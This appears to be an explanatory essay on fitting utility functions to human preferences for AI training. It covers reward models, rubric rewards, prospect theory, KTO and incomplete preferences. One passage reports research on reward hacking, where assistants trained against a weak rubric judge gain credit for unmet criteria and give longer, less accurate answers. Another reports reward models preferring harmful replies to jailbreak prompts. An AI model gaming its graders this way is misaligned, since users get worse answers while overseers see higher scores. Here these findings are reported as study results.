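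If the developers had left campus history out, grant information would have come first, so the ranking depends on which replies they included. The judges who need aid could also change the ranking by falsely claiming to prefer campus history to essay tips. The shares would then become 60% for grant information, 50% for campus history and 40% for essay tips.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility if hidden context affects every reply independently and in the same way, like random noise. Income breaks this condition because it matters far more to the grant reply than to the other two. They also prove that no method can always recover average utility from comparisons alone, however many it gets.

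A developer may not always want average utility, which depends on how the developer aligns people's utility scales. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that averaging also gives more influence to people with the most extreme preferences, which could be dangerous. Borda count limits that influence, but it also limits the influence of the student who badly needs the grant.

### Helpful, harmless or both

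The hidden context can also be the question that the judges answered. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which half of the comparisons recorded which reply was more helpful and the other half which was less harmful. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. They measured how often each model scored the harmful reply above the safe one, and how often it agreed with people about which of two replies to an ordinary request was more helpful.

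| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers the harmful reply | Agrees about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by average | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, ranked by low end | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows show the proposed remedy, a reward model that estimates a range of utilities for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that the judges disagreed or applied different standards. Developers can rank replies by the low end of the range, so a reply that is very helpful by one standard but very harmful by another scores badly. Ranking this way halves the rate of harmful choices compared with the standard model, but lowers agreement about helpfulness by two percentage points.

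Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train assistants with them. Ranking by the low end is also a value judgment. In the college example, it would favour essay tips, whose lowest utility for anyone is 1, over grant information, whose lowest is 0.

### Checklists as utility functions

If mixing standards causes the trouble, a developer can score each standard separately. Since 2025 many have done this with rubrics, which are checklists of weighted criteria. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) argue that a single learned reward can't be interpreted and fails to capture the many sides of a good reply. With a rubric, anyone can read what the assistant gets points for.

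Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science. Another language model then checked which criteria each reply met. In one version of the reward, essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common error 0.9. The reward was the total weight of the criteria the reply met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

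The rubric score is a weighted sum, so it assumes additive independence. Suppose someone asks about sudden chest pain, and the rubric has one essential criterion (tell them to get emergency care) with weight 1, two important criteria with weight 0.7 each, and three optional criteria with weight 0.3 each. The weights add up to 3.3. A reply that never mentions emergency care but meets all the other criteria scores 2.3/3.3, or 0.70, while a reply that meets only the essential criterion and one important one scores 1.7/3.3, or 0.52. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls this compensation, because easy criteria make up for a missed critical one.

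Several methods from 2026 try to fix this, but additive assumptions tend to return in them:

- One method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* discusses gives credit for a group of criteria only if the reply meets all of them. Within the group this acts like the multiplicative formula for cancer drugs, but the groups still add up.
- *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) draws a graph of which criteria depend on which. If a reply gets the diagnosis wrong, for instance, the graph can lower its credit for explaining that diagnosis. The reward is then an expected utility, calculated from the adjusted probability that the reply meets each criterion. It depends only on those separate probabilities, so it can't express that two criteria are worth more together.
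- *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, scores several attributes and gives an attribute a penalty score if the agent breaks a strict rule. But the attributes then enter a weighted sum. If the penalty score were 0 on an attribute with a weight of 1, and two attributes with weights of 3 were perfect, the total would still be 6/7, or 0.86.

*RUBAS* also uses different weights for different types of request, so each type gets its own small domain. Its developers picked the weights by testing which ones worked best in training. As with the cars, we can't assume that these weights express anyone's values.

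Criteria with equal weights can also affect the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that some judges score each criterion on a continuous scale, and that the gap in score between meeting and missing a criterion can vary between criteria. Suppose the judge gives 0.9 if an answer states the right dose and 0.1 if it doesn't, but 0.6 if the tone is reassuring and 0.4 if it isn't. With equal weights, the dose can change the reward by four times as much as the tone. The same dependence on range made waiting time outweigh years of life for the health planner.

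Developers have a practical reason to keep summing scores across criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) reports that the strongest model it tested met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks, and five models did so on fewer than 5%. A model that independently meets each of 20 criteria 95% of the time would meet all of them only 36% of the time. If only perfect replies earned a reward, a weaker model would rarely get a reward to learn from. Designers of driving rewards faced a similar problem when a realistic crash penalty stopped the car from moving.

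### Higher scores and better answers

Gunjal and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that scores replies with rubrics written by physicians. The model scored 35.9% when its training reward came from rubrics written by a language model with access to a good answer, and 34.8% when people wrote the rubrics. It scored 31.7% when the reward came from a judge comparing each reply with a reference answer, and 23.9% when the judge marked each reply from 1 to 10.

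In that test the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one overall mark. In the main experiments, this beat the weighted sum, which Gunjal and colleagues say is easier to interpret but can be brittle. A generic checklist used for every question, with criteria such as "the response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each question. Medicine is therefore too broad for a single list of attributes here. The developers needed a separate small utility function for each question, which a language model wrote.

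Some of these gains may not reflect better replies, because GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judged the replies both during training and in the main evaluations. A reply that it wrongly scored highly in training could also score highly in the test. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a similar model with either GPT-4o-mini or a stronger model as the judge, then had three leading models recheck the results. Among the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly marked as met as training went on, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%. The most common error was marking a two-part criterion as met when the reply satisfied only one part.

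Training with a stronger judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Models grading by rubric still rated the trained assistant's replies higher than the untrained assistant's, but the same kind of models rated the untrained assistant's higher when they judged overall quality without a rubric. Training had made replies more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The rubrics mostly gave points for including things, so a longer reply had many ways to gain points and few to lose them. Judgments without a rubric have biases of their own, but these are unlikely to explain the fall in factual accuracy.

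Evidence on whether the gains carry over to other tasks is mixed. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, Gunjal and colleagues' science model also did up to 7% better, in relative terms, than a model trained on simple marks. This is good evidence because the questions have right answers and need no judge. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) trained three models on general chat, and all three also improved on 1,000 difficult health conversations.

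*Autorubric* (2026) reports a small training run on 402 prompts, each with many instructions. On 81 held-out prompts, the number of perfect replies rose from 21 to 30 while replies became a third shorter, which suggests that rubrics need not reward length. On a separate test of instruction-following, results were no worse for eight of nine types of instruction, and the largest gain was 4.5 percentage points. But the average training score began to fall after the third of five passes through the data.

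The most direct evidence that rubric training in one domain can make a model worse at other tasks comes from *EvoRubrics* (2026), which compared several rubric methods for medicine. Earlier methods often left models worse at general conversation and at following instructions than they were before rubric training. The paper's own method, which keeps rewriting the rubrics as the model learns, largely avoided this. *EvoRubrics* argues that fixed rubrics cause the decline by leading a model to learn the peculiarities of its training domain.

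## Do people choose as the theory says, and alike in every domain?

Anyone who fits a utility function to a person's answers, whether about kidney patients or chat replies, assumes that the person chooses roughly as expected utility theory describes and that their future answers will resemble their past ones. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions for decades, mostly with gambles for money.

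### A sure million or a gamble

In 1952 Maurice Allais presented an audience of economists with choices like these:

| Option | Chance of nothing | Chance of $1 million | Chance of $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 1B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| 2A | 89% | 11% | 0 |
| 2B | 90% | 0 | 10% |

Most people choose 1A over 1B, and 2B over 2A. To see whether any utility function fits both choices, set the utility of nothing to 0 and the utility of 1 million dollars to 1, which the theory permits because the scale is arbitrary. Let r be the utility of 5 million. Choosing 1A requires

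1 > 0.89 × 1 + 0.10 × r, so r < 1.1

Choosing 2B requires

0.10 × r > 0.11 × 1, so r > 1.1

No number satisfies both, whatever the person's wealth or the shape of her utility curve. The two pairs differ only in an 89% chance of a million, which is part of both options in the first pair and neither option in the second. Under the independence axiom, a part that two options share should not affect the choice between them.

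Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, found the same pattern among 156 money managers, who chose between prizes that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. Most preferred a sure $25,000 to a bet that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was above 35. When the researchers removed the $25,000 that both options paid below 30 points, most managers preferred the riskier option. This switch, which 53% of the managers made, violates independence.

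### How prospect theory fits the Allais choices

Prospect theory replaces the utility curve with two functions. The value function applies to gains and losses from a reference point, such as what the person has now, instead of to total wealth. The weighting function turns each probability p into a decision weight. In the 1992 version they are:

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

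w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where γ is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses

These numbers are medians for 25 graduate students who chose between gambles and sure sums. The 2.25 means a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. For gains, the weights are about 5.5% for a 1% chance, 42% for a 50% chance, and 91% for a 99% chance.

The best prize in a gamble gets the weight w of its probability. Each lower prize gets the weight for winning at least that prize, minus the weight for winning something better. In option 1B, the 5 million gets w(0.10), or 0.186, and the 1 million gets w(0.99) − w(0.10), or 0.725. Let r now stand for the value of 5 million, with the value of 1 million set to 1. Then 1A beats 1B if 0.186r + 0.725 is less than 1, so r must be below about 1.47. 2B beats 2A if 0.186r is more than w(0.11), or 0.195, so r must be above about 1.05. Any r between those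 limits fits both choices. Reducing the chance of winning from 100% to 99% lowers the weight by almost 9 points, while reducing it from 11% to 10% lowers the weight by less than one.

The median value function, with an exponent of 0.88, falls outside those limits, however. It makes 5 million dollars worth 4.1 times as much as 1 million, so the formula predicts that the median student would choose 1B and 2B. The exponent came from gambles for at most 400 dollars, and people's value functions probably flatten much more over millions.

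The formula does better with the smaller prizes that Kahneman and Tversky used in *Prospect Theory* (1979). They offered people 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain, or a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and 82% took the sure sum. Between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, 83% chose the larger prize. If 2,400 pounds has a value of 1, the 1992 formula gives the first gamble a value of 0.92, less than the sure sum. In the second pair, it gives the chance of the larger prize 0.346 and the chance of the smaller one 0.339, so it matches the majority's choice in both cases.

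The formulas also describe a pattern that a utility function for wealth has trouble with. The table shows the median sure amounts that the students in the 1992 study found as good as a gamble:

| Chance | Of winning $100 | Average | Of losing $100 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Gain of $14 | $5 | Loss of $8 | −$5 |
| 95% | Gain of $78 | $95 | Loss of $84 | −$95 |

In a study of 25 students, 22 tended to take risks for an unlikely gain or to avoid a likely loss, but to be cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses. The students also needed a possible gain of 202 dollars before they would accept an even chance of losing 100.

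### Small bets and large ones

Reluctance to take small bets causes a further problem for expected utility. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110, however much money she has, and a concave utility function for wealth explains this. Then gaining 110 dollars would add no more utility than losing 100 would take away. A dollar at the top of this 210-dollar range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much to her as one at the bottom.

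The same step applies to the next 210 dollars, and the next. If a dollar is now worth 1 unit to her, all the money in the world adds at most 210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 2,310 units. Dollars also become more valuable as she gets poorer, and losing 1,680 dollars takes away at least 2,400 units. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing 1,680 dollars or gaining any sum, however large. The economist Matthew Rabin, who published this argument in 2000, lowered the 1,680 to 1,000 with a sharper calculation.

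Hardly anyone is that cautious, so the curve of a utility function for wealth probably doesn't explain why people refuse small bets. Loss aversion can explain it without implying absurd caution about large bets. If an engineer fits a curve for money to choices between small gambles and then uses it to advise on a mortgage, the advice may be far too cautious, even though both decisions are about money. Zvi Safra and Uzi Segal later showed that many rival theories have the same problem if they also define utility over final wealth.

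### Predicting thousands of choices

Prospect theory fits the famous examples, but it might predict poorly elsewhere. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes an open competition to predict how people would choose in 60 new problems involving gambles. Each entry's score was the number of people whose average choice would predict another person's choice as well as the entry did. The winner, which combined machine learning with psychological theory, scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning scored 22.7, and the only entry that used no psychological theory scored 15.2.

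Nearly all the good entries relied on a model called BEAST, which assumes that people respond mainly to an option's average payoff and to the chance of regretting their choice. On 48 problems of the kind that prospect theory was built for, BEAST's squared error was about half that of the best version of prospect theory. The comparison slightly favours BEAST because the researchers fitted it to more data. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* uses an earlier round of the competition to argue that a field can keep the same assumptions for decades when others would predict better.

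Bourgin and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, then released a much larger dataset of over 240,000 judgments on more than 13,000 problems. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used data on this scale to train neural networks that were each constrained to fit a particular theory but could learn the best curves for it. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, even with the best curves, neither utility models nor prospect theory could explain much of the variation in people's choices. In the theory that did best, people mix several strategies, depending on features of the gamble such as its largest and smallest payoffs and how much the payoffs vary.

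That would suggest that no single curve describes how people choose, even among simple gambles. But Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, showed that part of the result depends on where the data came from. The large dataset came from workers on Mechanical Turk and the older one from laboratories. A network fitted to the laboratory data had a squared error (times 100) of 0.53 on new laboratory problems and 2.77 on the online problems. A network fitted to the online data also did worse on the laboratory problems.

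Online workers often split close to evenly even when one gamble was better by any reasonable standard, which suggested that many were guessing. When Thomas and colleagues added guessing and random error to the laboratory model, its error on the online problems fell to 1.53. These results are a reason not to estimate β in the noisy choice model on a survey website and then use it for decisions in a hospital.

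Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026), in *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, used a language model to extract reasons from people's written explanations of their choices. The choices those reasons implied matched the actual choices 95% of the time. Reasons varied mainly with the structure of the problem and less from person to person, so the same person will often use different reasons for different gambles.

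*Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes a model that learned to predict choices from the large online dataset and explain its predictions. Prospect theory came up 113 times in those explanations and expected utility theory 19 times. This is weak evidence about people, since the model could have learned from textbooks that prospect theory is popular.

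*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* reports a more useful result for designers who want a function they can inspect. The researchers trained a large model, Centaur, on a wide range of psychology experiments. In one experiment, people chose between products with several attributes, and the researchers looked for choices that Centaur predicted and a simpler model didn't. They used these cases to build a small, interpretable model for that task alone, which predicted choices as well as Centaur did.

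### What AI developers did with these findings

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people judge an action only by its average outcome. Sumeet Singh, Jonathan Lacotte, Anirudha Majumdar and Marco Pavone (2018) replaced the average with a family of measures that runs from the average to the worst case, and inferred from behaviour which one each person uses. They tested the method on ten people in a driving game. The method reproduced their driving styles, from very cautious to neutral about risk, and predicted behaviour better than a risk-neutral model, especially when a collision was possible. The study doesn't show whether the measures would fit the same drivers on a real road.

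*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021), written for people who build robots, recommends a mixture similar to the one that won the prediction competition. It concludes that machine learning can predict decisions better than existing theories if it has enough data, and will probably do better still with help from psychology.

The best-known borrowing from prospect theory is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, or KTO, a way to train language models from feedback. Its main rival, direct preference optimisation (DPO), adjusts a model using pairs of replies in which people preferred one to the other. KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each reply. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, define the gain from a reply by how much likelier the trained model is to write it than the original model was. They measure this on a logarithmic scale, r, and compare it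 with a reference point, z, which is the average shift over the replies the trained model would write. For a good reply, the value is

v = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r − z)))

The sign of r − z is reversed for a bad reply, so training makes that reply less likely. This S-shaped curve flattens away from the reference point, like the value function in prospect theory. With β at 0.1, raising r from 0 to 10 above the reference point increases the value from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 40 to 50 above adds only 0.01.

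KTO matched or beat DPO on language models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, one model got 53.5% right after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. When the researchers replaced the curve with a straight line, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

These results don't show that prospect theory describes what users value. KTO has no probability weighting, because people never see the full range of replies a model might write. By default it also has no loss aversion, since it gives good and bad replies the same weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best settings usually gave somewhat more weight to good replies, the opposite of loss aversion, though they expect this to change in tasks such as preventing toxic output. They also suggest that one reason KTO works has little to do with human values. Its curve is flat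 at both ends, so training mostly ignores extreme examples, many of which may be mislabelled. Developers have kept using the method for practical reasons. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, uses it to make reasoning models more accurate about facts, and notes that it works well with unequal numbers of good and bad labels.

### Should an adviser correct these choices?

Defenders of expected utility can accept that people violate it but argue that the violations are mistakes. On this view, an AI adviser should correct these mistakes by using the utility function that a person would have after thinking carefully.

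Savage gave the best-known example of such a correction. He imagined Allais's gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2B | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Tickets 12–100 make no difference within either pair, and the first 11 tickets are the same in both pairs. Savage had preferred 1A and 2B, but changed his mind about the second pair after seeing the table.

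If the reply is right, other people should also change their minds when they see the conflict, but the evidence is mixed. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in 1974 that people often kept violating independence after reading a clear argument for it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which axioms they wanted their choices to obey, then showed them where their choices broke those axioms, and many revised their choices to fit. John List and Michael Haigh (2005) found that professional traders violated the theory less often than students, which suggests experience helps. Still, more than half of Tversky and Kahneman's money managers violated it too.

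Someone who accepts the correction still has to decide which choice to change. She can be consistent by choosing 1A and 2A, which puts r below 1.1, or 1B and 2B, which puts it above. An adviser who fits a function to her first choice will give different advice from one who fits it to her second, and both functions are consistent with the axioms.

The case for correction is strongest when mistakes add up. Suppose an AI system can make a thousand small, independent investments for Ana, each with an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 110. If it copies her reluctance to take a single such bet and declines them all, it gives up an average gain of 5,000 dollars to avoid a 7% chance of an overall loss. She would probably want it to ignore her reluctance, provided she could afford the rare bad run.

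The case for treating a departure from the theory as a mistake is weaker when it may reflect something the person cares about. Getting nothing after turning down a sure million may be worse for her than getting nothing after choosing between two long shots. If the designer lists these as different outcomes, each can have its own utility, and her choices no longer contradict expected utility. Some of the preference seems to come from the risk of ending up with nothing. Elif Incekara-Hafalir, Eungsik Kim and Jack Stecher (2021) added a pair of gambles in which neither option was certain but only one could pay nothing, and found that the wish to avoid getting nothing explained the violations better than a taste for certainty did. But a designer who can always add a feeling to the outcome can make any choice look consistent. The utility function also becomes harder to use, because the utility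 of an outcome now depends on what else was on offer.

A designer can show the person Savage's table and let her revise either choice. If she sees the conflict and keeps both choices, an adviser who overrides her can no longer claim to be correcting a miscalculation.

### Cautious with money, bold on a mountain

Someone who satisfies the axioms perfectly in one domain might seem to have a different utility function in another. Tversky and Kahneman found signs of this even among gambles. When students valued the same gamble in different sessions, their answers had an average correlation of only 0.55. Correlations between different types of gamble, such as likely gains and unlikely losses, ranged from −0.23 to 0.17. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that there was no general trait of risk aversion.

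The psychologists Elke Weber, Ann-Renée Blais and Nancy Betz (2002) asked people how likely they were to take risks with money, health and safety, recreation, ethics and social life. Few people were consistently cautious or bold. The researchers also asked how risky and how beneficial each activity seemed, and differences in those perceptions accounted for much of the variation between domains. A mountaineer who keeps her savings in a bank may think climbing is less risky than other people think it is, so her choices, like the commuter's, may reflect beliefs as well as values.

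Different attitudes to risk across domains don't in themselves violate expected utility. A person's utility can be nearly a straight line in years of life and sharply curved in money, because these are different attributes. Such differences are harder to reconcile with the theory when the outcomes are all money. Liran Einav, Amy Finkelstein, Iuliana Pascu and Mark Cullen (2012) studied this case using real decisions by employees of the aluminium company Alcoa, who chose among five kinds of insurance and decided how to invest their retirement savings. Workers who took more risk than their colleagues on one kind of insurance tended to do so on the others. The link between insurance and retirement savings was considerably weaker, though it was stronger among people with more financial knowledge. The researchers estimated that at most 30% of the workers made choices that could be consistent across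 all six decisions.

Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) tested for a general trait more directly by giving 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking. These included questionnaires, games with real payoffs, and counts of risky activities such as smoking. The questionnaires showed a general tendency to take risks, which also predicted the risky activities and was stable when 109 of the adults repeated the tests six months later. But the games correlated only weakly with the questionnaires. So a person may well have a lasting general attitude to risk, and the gambles that economists use to build utility functions may be a poor way to measure it.

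### The same kidney question ten times

Moral judgments may be more or less stable than choices about money. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. The analysis covered 19 people in one study and 52 in another.

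When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, people chose the same patient at least 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, people changed their answers 10–18% of the time according to the abstract, but 10–15% according to the discussion. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 participants changed their answer on at least one repeated pair.

These figures measure how often people departed from their own usual answer, so they understate how often two surveys of the same person would disagree. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten counts as changing her answer 20% of the time, but two of her ten sessions chosen at random would disagree 36% of the time.

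People don't seem to change their answers out of carelessness. Changed answers on controversial pairs took longer than usual ones, and participants in the larger study could go back after each choice but did so less than 2% of the time on the repeated pairs. People changed their answers more often when the weights estimated for them gave the two patients nearly equal scores. The noisy choice model predicts this, so changed answers are compatible with a fixed utility function.

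Boerstler and colleagues suspected that the functions changed as well. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, applied the models to every possible pair of patients, and measured how often two models agreed. As a baseline, they fitted models in the same way to simulated people who always followed a fixed rule.

| Models compared | Smaller study | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
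| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
| Different people | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Same simulated person, fixed rule | 88.3% | 88.6% |

The gap of about 8 points between real and simulated people could mean that people's weights change between sessions, but random errors, which the simulated people never made, would also make the fitted models differ. A fairer test would have simulated people with fixed weights and realistic errors. The comparison between people is more striking, since a person agreed with her past self only about 6 points more often than with a stranger.

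The participants were a small group, mostly Americans, with nothing at stake, and Boerstler and colleagues say that doctors or kidney patients might answer differently. If the results hold more widely, changes in people's answers may explain some of the wrong predictions in the heart transplant study. The answers that change are also those on the hard cases, which are the most useful for estimating a person's weights.

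### When a separate function is worth trusting

This variation gives a designer good reason to build a separate function for each domain. A function fitted to Ana's insurance choices could misjudge how much risk she would accept in surgery or even, as the Alcoa workers' choices show, in her retirement savings.

But the same variation makes it harder to claim that each function reflects lasting values. People's answers changed with the subject, and also with the odds in a gamble, where researchers collected the data and the day of the survey. If Ana's different answers about money and surgery show that she has different values in those domains, then different answers on Monday and Thursday might show that her values changed midweek. A designer wouldn't give her a separate function for each day, so they need some evidence that a boundary between domains marks a difference in what she cares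 about, and that her answers within each domain don't depend on things she considers irrelevant.

Boerstler and colleagues advise against basing policies on important matters such as kidney allocation on surveys that question people only once. A designer can ask the same people the same questions a few weeks later, in a different order and perhaps a different format, and fit a second set of weights. If both sets lead to the same choice of patient, that choice at least doesn't depend on the day of the survey. If the choices differ, the designer can treat the two patients as tied or leave the decision to a person.

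## Can all the values in a domain be put on one scale?

People who choose one kidney patient on Monday and the other on Thursday may have made a mistake or changed their minds. They may also have neither preferred one patient nor judged the two equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, because it gives each patient a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is higher. Some philosophers think this happens because people hold incommensurable values, which share no common scale. If they are right, the completeness axiom fails even for careful and consistent people.

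### A small improvement that settles nothing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who can stay in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. Suppose Ines faces this choice and, after much thought, can't say that either option is better. Now suppose her salary in the rich country would be 500 dollars a year higher, and she still can't say which option is better. She prefers the higher salary to the lower one, so if the two original options had been equally good to her, the raise would have made moving better. They were therefore not equally good to her.

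Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, and it shows why no single utility function fits Ines's preferences. Let D be the democracy, R the rich country, and R+ the rich country with the raise. She prefers R+ to R, so u(R+) must be greater than u(R). She has no preference between D and R, so u(D) must equal u(R), since unequal utilities would mean she preferred one of them. She also has no preference between D and R+, so u(D) must equal u(R+). But then u(R+) equals u(R), which contradicts her preference for R+ over R.

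A defender of utility functions can reply that Ines does have a ranking of the options but can't tell what it is. Her choices would then look like noisy choices between nearly equal options. But she would never pick the lower salary by mistake, so the noise would have to be much larger when she compares countries than when she compares salaries. That is possible, since dissimilar options are harder to compare. The argument therefore depends on whether she would still be unsure after unlimited information and reflection, which nobody can observe.

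Economists can model Ines without choosing a side. In 1962 Robert Aumann dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and represented a person by a set of utility functions. One option is better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every function in the set. Suppose Ines's utility is a weighted sum of freedom and security, and any weight on freedom from 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable to her:

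| Option | Freedom | Security | Utility with weight 0.4 on freedom | Utility with weight 0.6 on freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| R+ | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

R+ beats R at every weight, but D beats the other two at some weights and loses at others. The health planner's weights also had a range, but only because the analyst didn't know the exact weights, and each answer narrowed the range. If Ines really has a preferential gap, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call it, more questions will not narrow her range.

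A gap in someone's preferences can also come from their beliefs. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, a person has one utility function but a set of probabilities, and prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, give the example of someone who can't choose between two insurance policies, either because she doesn't know how likely she is to fall ill or because she doesn't know how much risk she is willing to bear. Information from an adviser can help with the first problem but not the second.

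### Experiments on unranked options

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) looked for gaps in people's preferences that come from their beliefs. In the experiment, 55 people, mostly students, chose 21 times between two urns of 100 red and black balls. Drawing a ball of their chosen colour paid 15 euros. They knew the mixture in urn A, which changed by five balls each time, from all red to all black, but not the mixture in urn B, which stayed the same. If they said they were indifferent, a fair random draw picked the urn.

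Someone who thinks urn B is 40% red should be indifferent only when urn A is also 40% red, so anyone with a single probability in mind should choose the indifferent option at most once. The same is true under several theories in which people dislike unknown odds. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 people who had made plainly bad choices, such as picking urn B over a certain win. Of the other 35, 48% chose the indifferent option more than once.

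When a sure 7.50 euros replaced urn B for a second group, 90% chose the indifferent option at most once, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. But people may like to mix two uncertain bets as a hedge, which is compatible with complete preferences. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) therefore tested whether people would pay to mix. Someone who values hedging should pay something for it, while someone who can't rank the bets need not. Among the people with the original pattern, about half behaved as if they had incomplete preferences, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both descriptions. Roughly a quarter of all participants therefore showed clear signs of incomplete preferences.

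Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, asked people to bet on which of two shapes was larger and let them split the bet between the shapes. Participants also gave a figure or a range for the known chance of winning that they considered as good as each bet. Many choices fitted standard expected utility. Those that didn't often conflicted even with very general models of complete preferences. For example, someone might value each bet at 45% to 55% and also choose to mix them equally. Everyone wanted to bet on the larger shape, so the gaps in their preferences came from their beliefs about the shapes, and the experiment provides little evidence about clashes between values.

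Nielsen and Rigotti studied gaps in people's tastes as well as their beliefs. They asked 639 Americans to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. People could rank either gamble higher, call them equal, or say "I don't know how I rank" them. The researchers told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and use those tastes to choose a gamble for payment. The algorithm would ignore any "I don't know" answers, so people had a reason not to guess.

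Of the participants, 39% reported at least one pair of gambles they couldn't rank, but this happened in only about 3% of comparisons. People seemed to distinguish unranked pairs from ties. When asked to compare a gamble with itself, 93% called the two equal and under 1% said they didn't know. They also reported ties mostly between similar gambles, and unranked pairs mostly between gambles with very different payoffs. Beliefs about the odds explained little, since 37% of new participants still reported an unranked pair when given the exact odds. This suggests that people were unsure how much risk they liked.

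Halevy and colleagues object that this payment scheme doesn't guarantee that honest answers are the most profitable, and that people who preferred to randomise had no way to teach the algorithm that. Still, the low rate of gaps is encouraging for fitting utility functions to simple gambles, and Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices probably approximate people's tastes fairly well for such gambles.

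The low rate is weaker evidence about choices like Ines's, because every outcome was a sum of money and the participants never had to weigh freedom against security. If gaps are more common between very different options, they may be much more common in organ allocation or medicine. Nielsen and Rigotti expect this, and they found that 76% of another 200 people reported at least one gap when the gambles were harder. But those gambles hid some payoffs or gave them as formulas, so the gaps may reflect missing information and difficult arithmetic.

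When the same people had to choose, they reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated in the other version, and 95% of people did so at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these people had gaps in their preferences that they were unaware of. In support of this, the pairs with the most reversals were also the ones that other people most often left unranked. The noisy choice model could also explain this pattern, because a pair that many people find hard will produce many errors.

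People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a study in which people either chose between two programmes for cleaning up a polluted beach or filled in a missing value to make the programmes equally good. Psychologists have found systematic differences between the results of these two methods, and people tend to give the more prominent attribute, such as pollution, more weight when they choose. If someone had a clear preference, the method shouldn't matter. An analyst who uses only one method will miss the problem and report a single precise weight.

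### When a choice must be made anyway

Defenders of completeness point out that Ines has to live somewhere and that allocation software has to select a patient. But if a designer records every choice she makes as a preference, the system can't distinguish her arbitrary choices from her considered ones, and it will use both to predict what she wants next.

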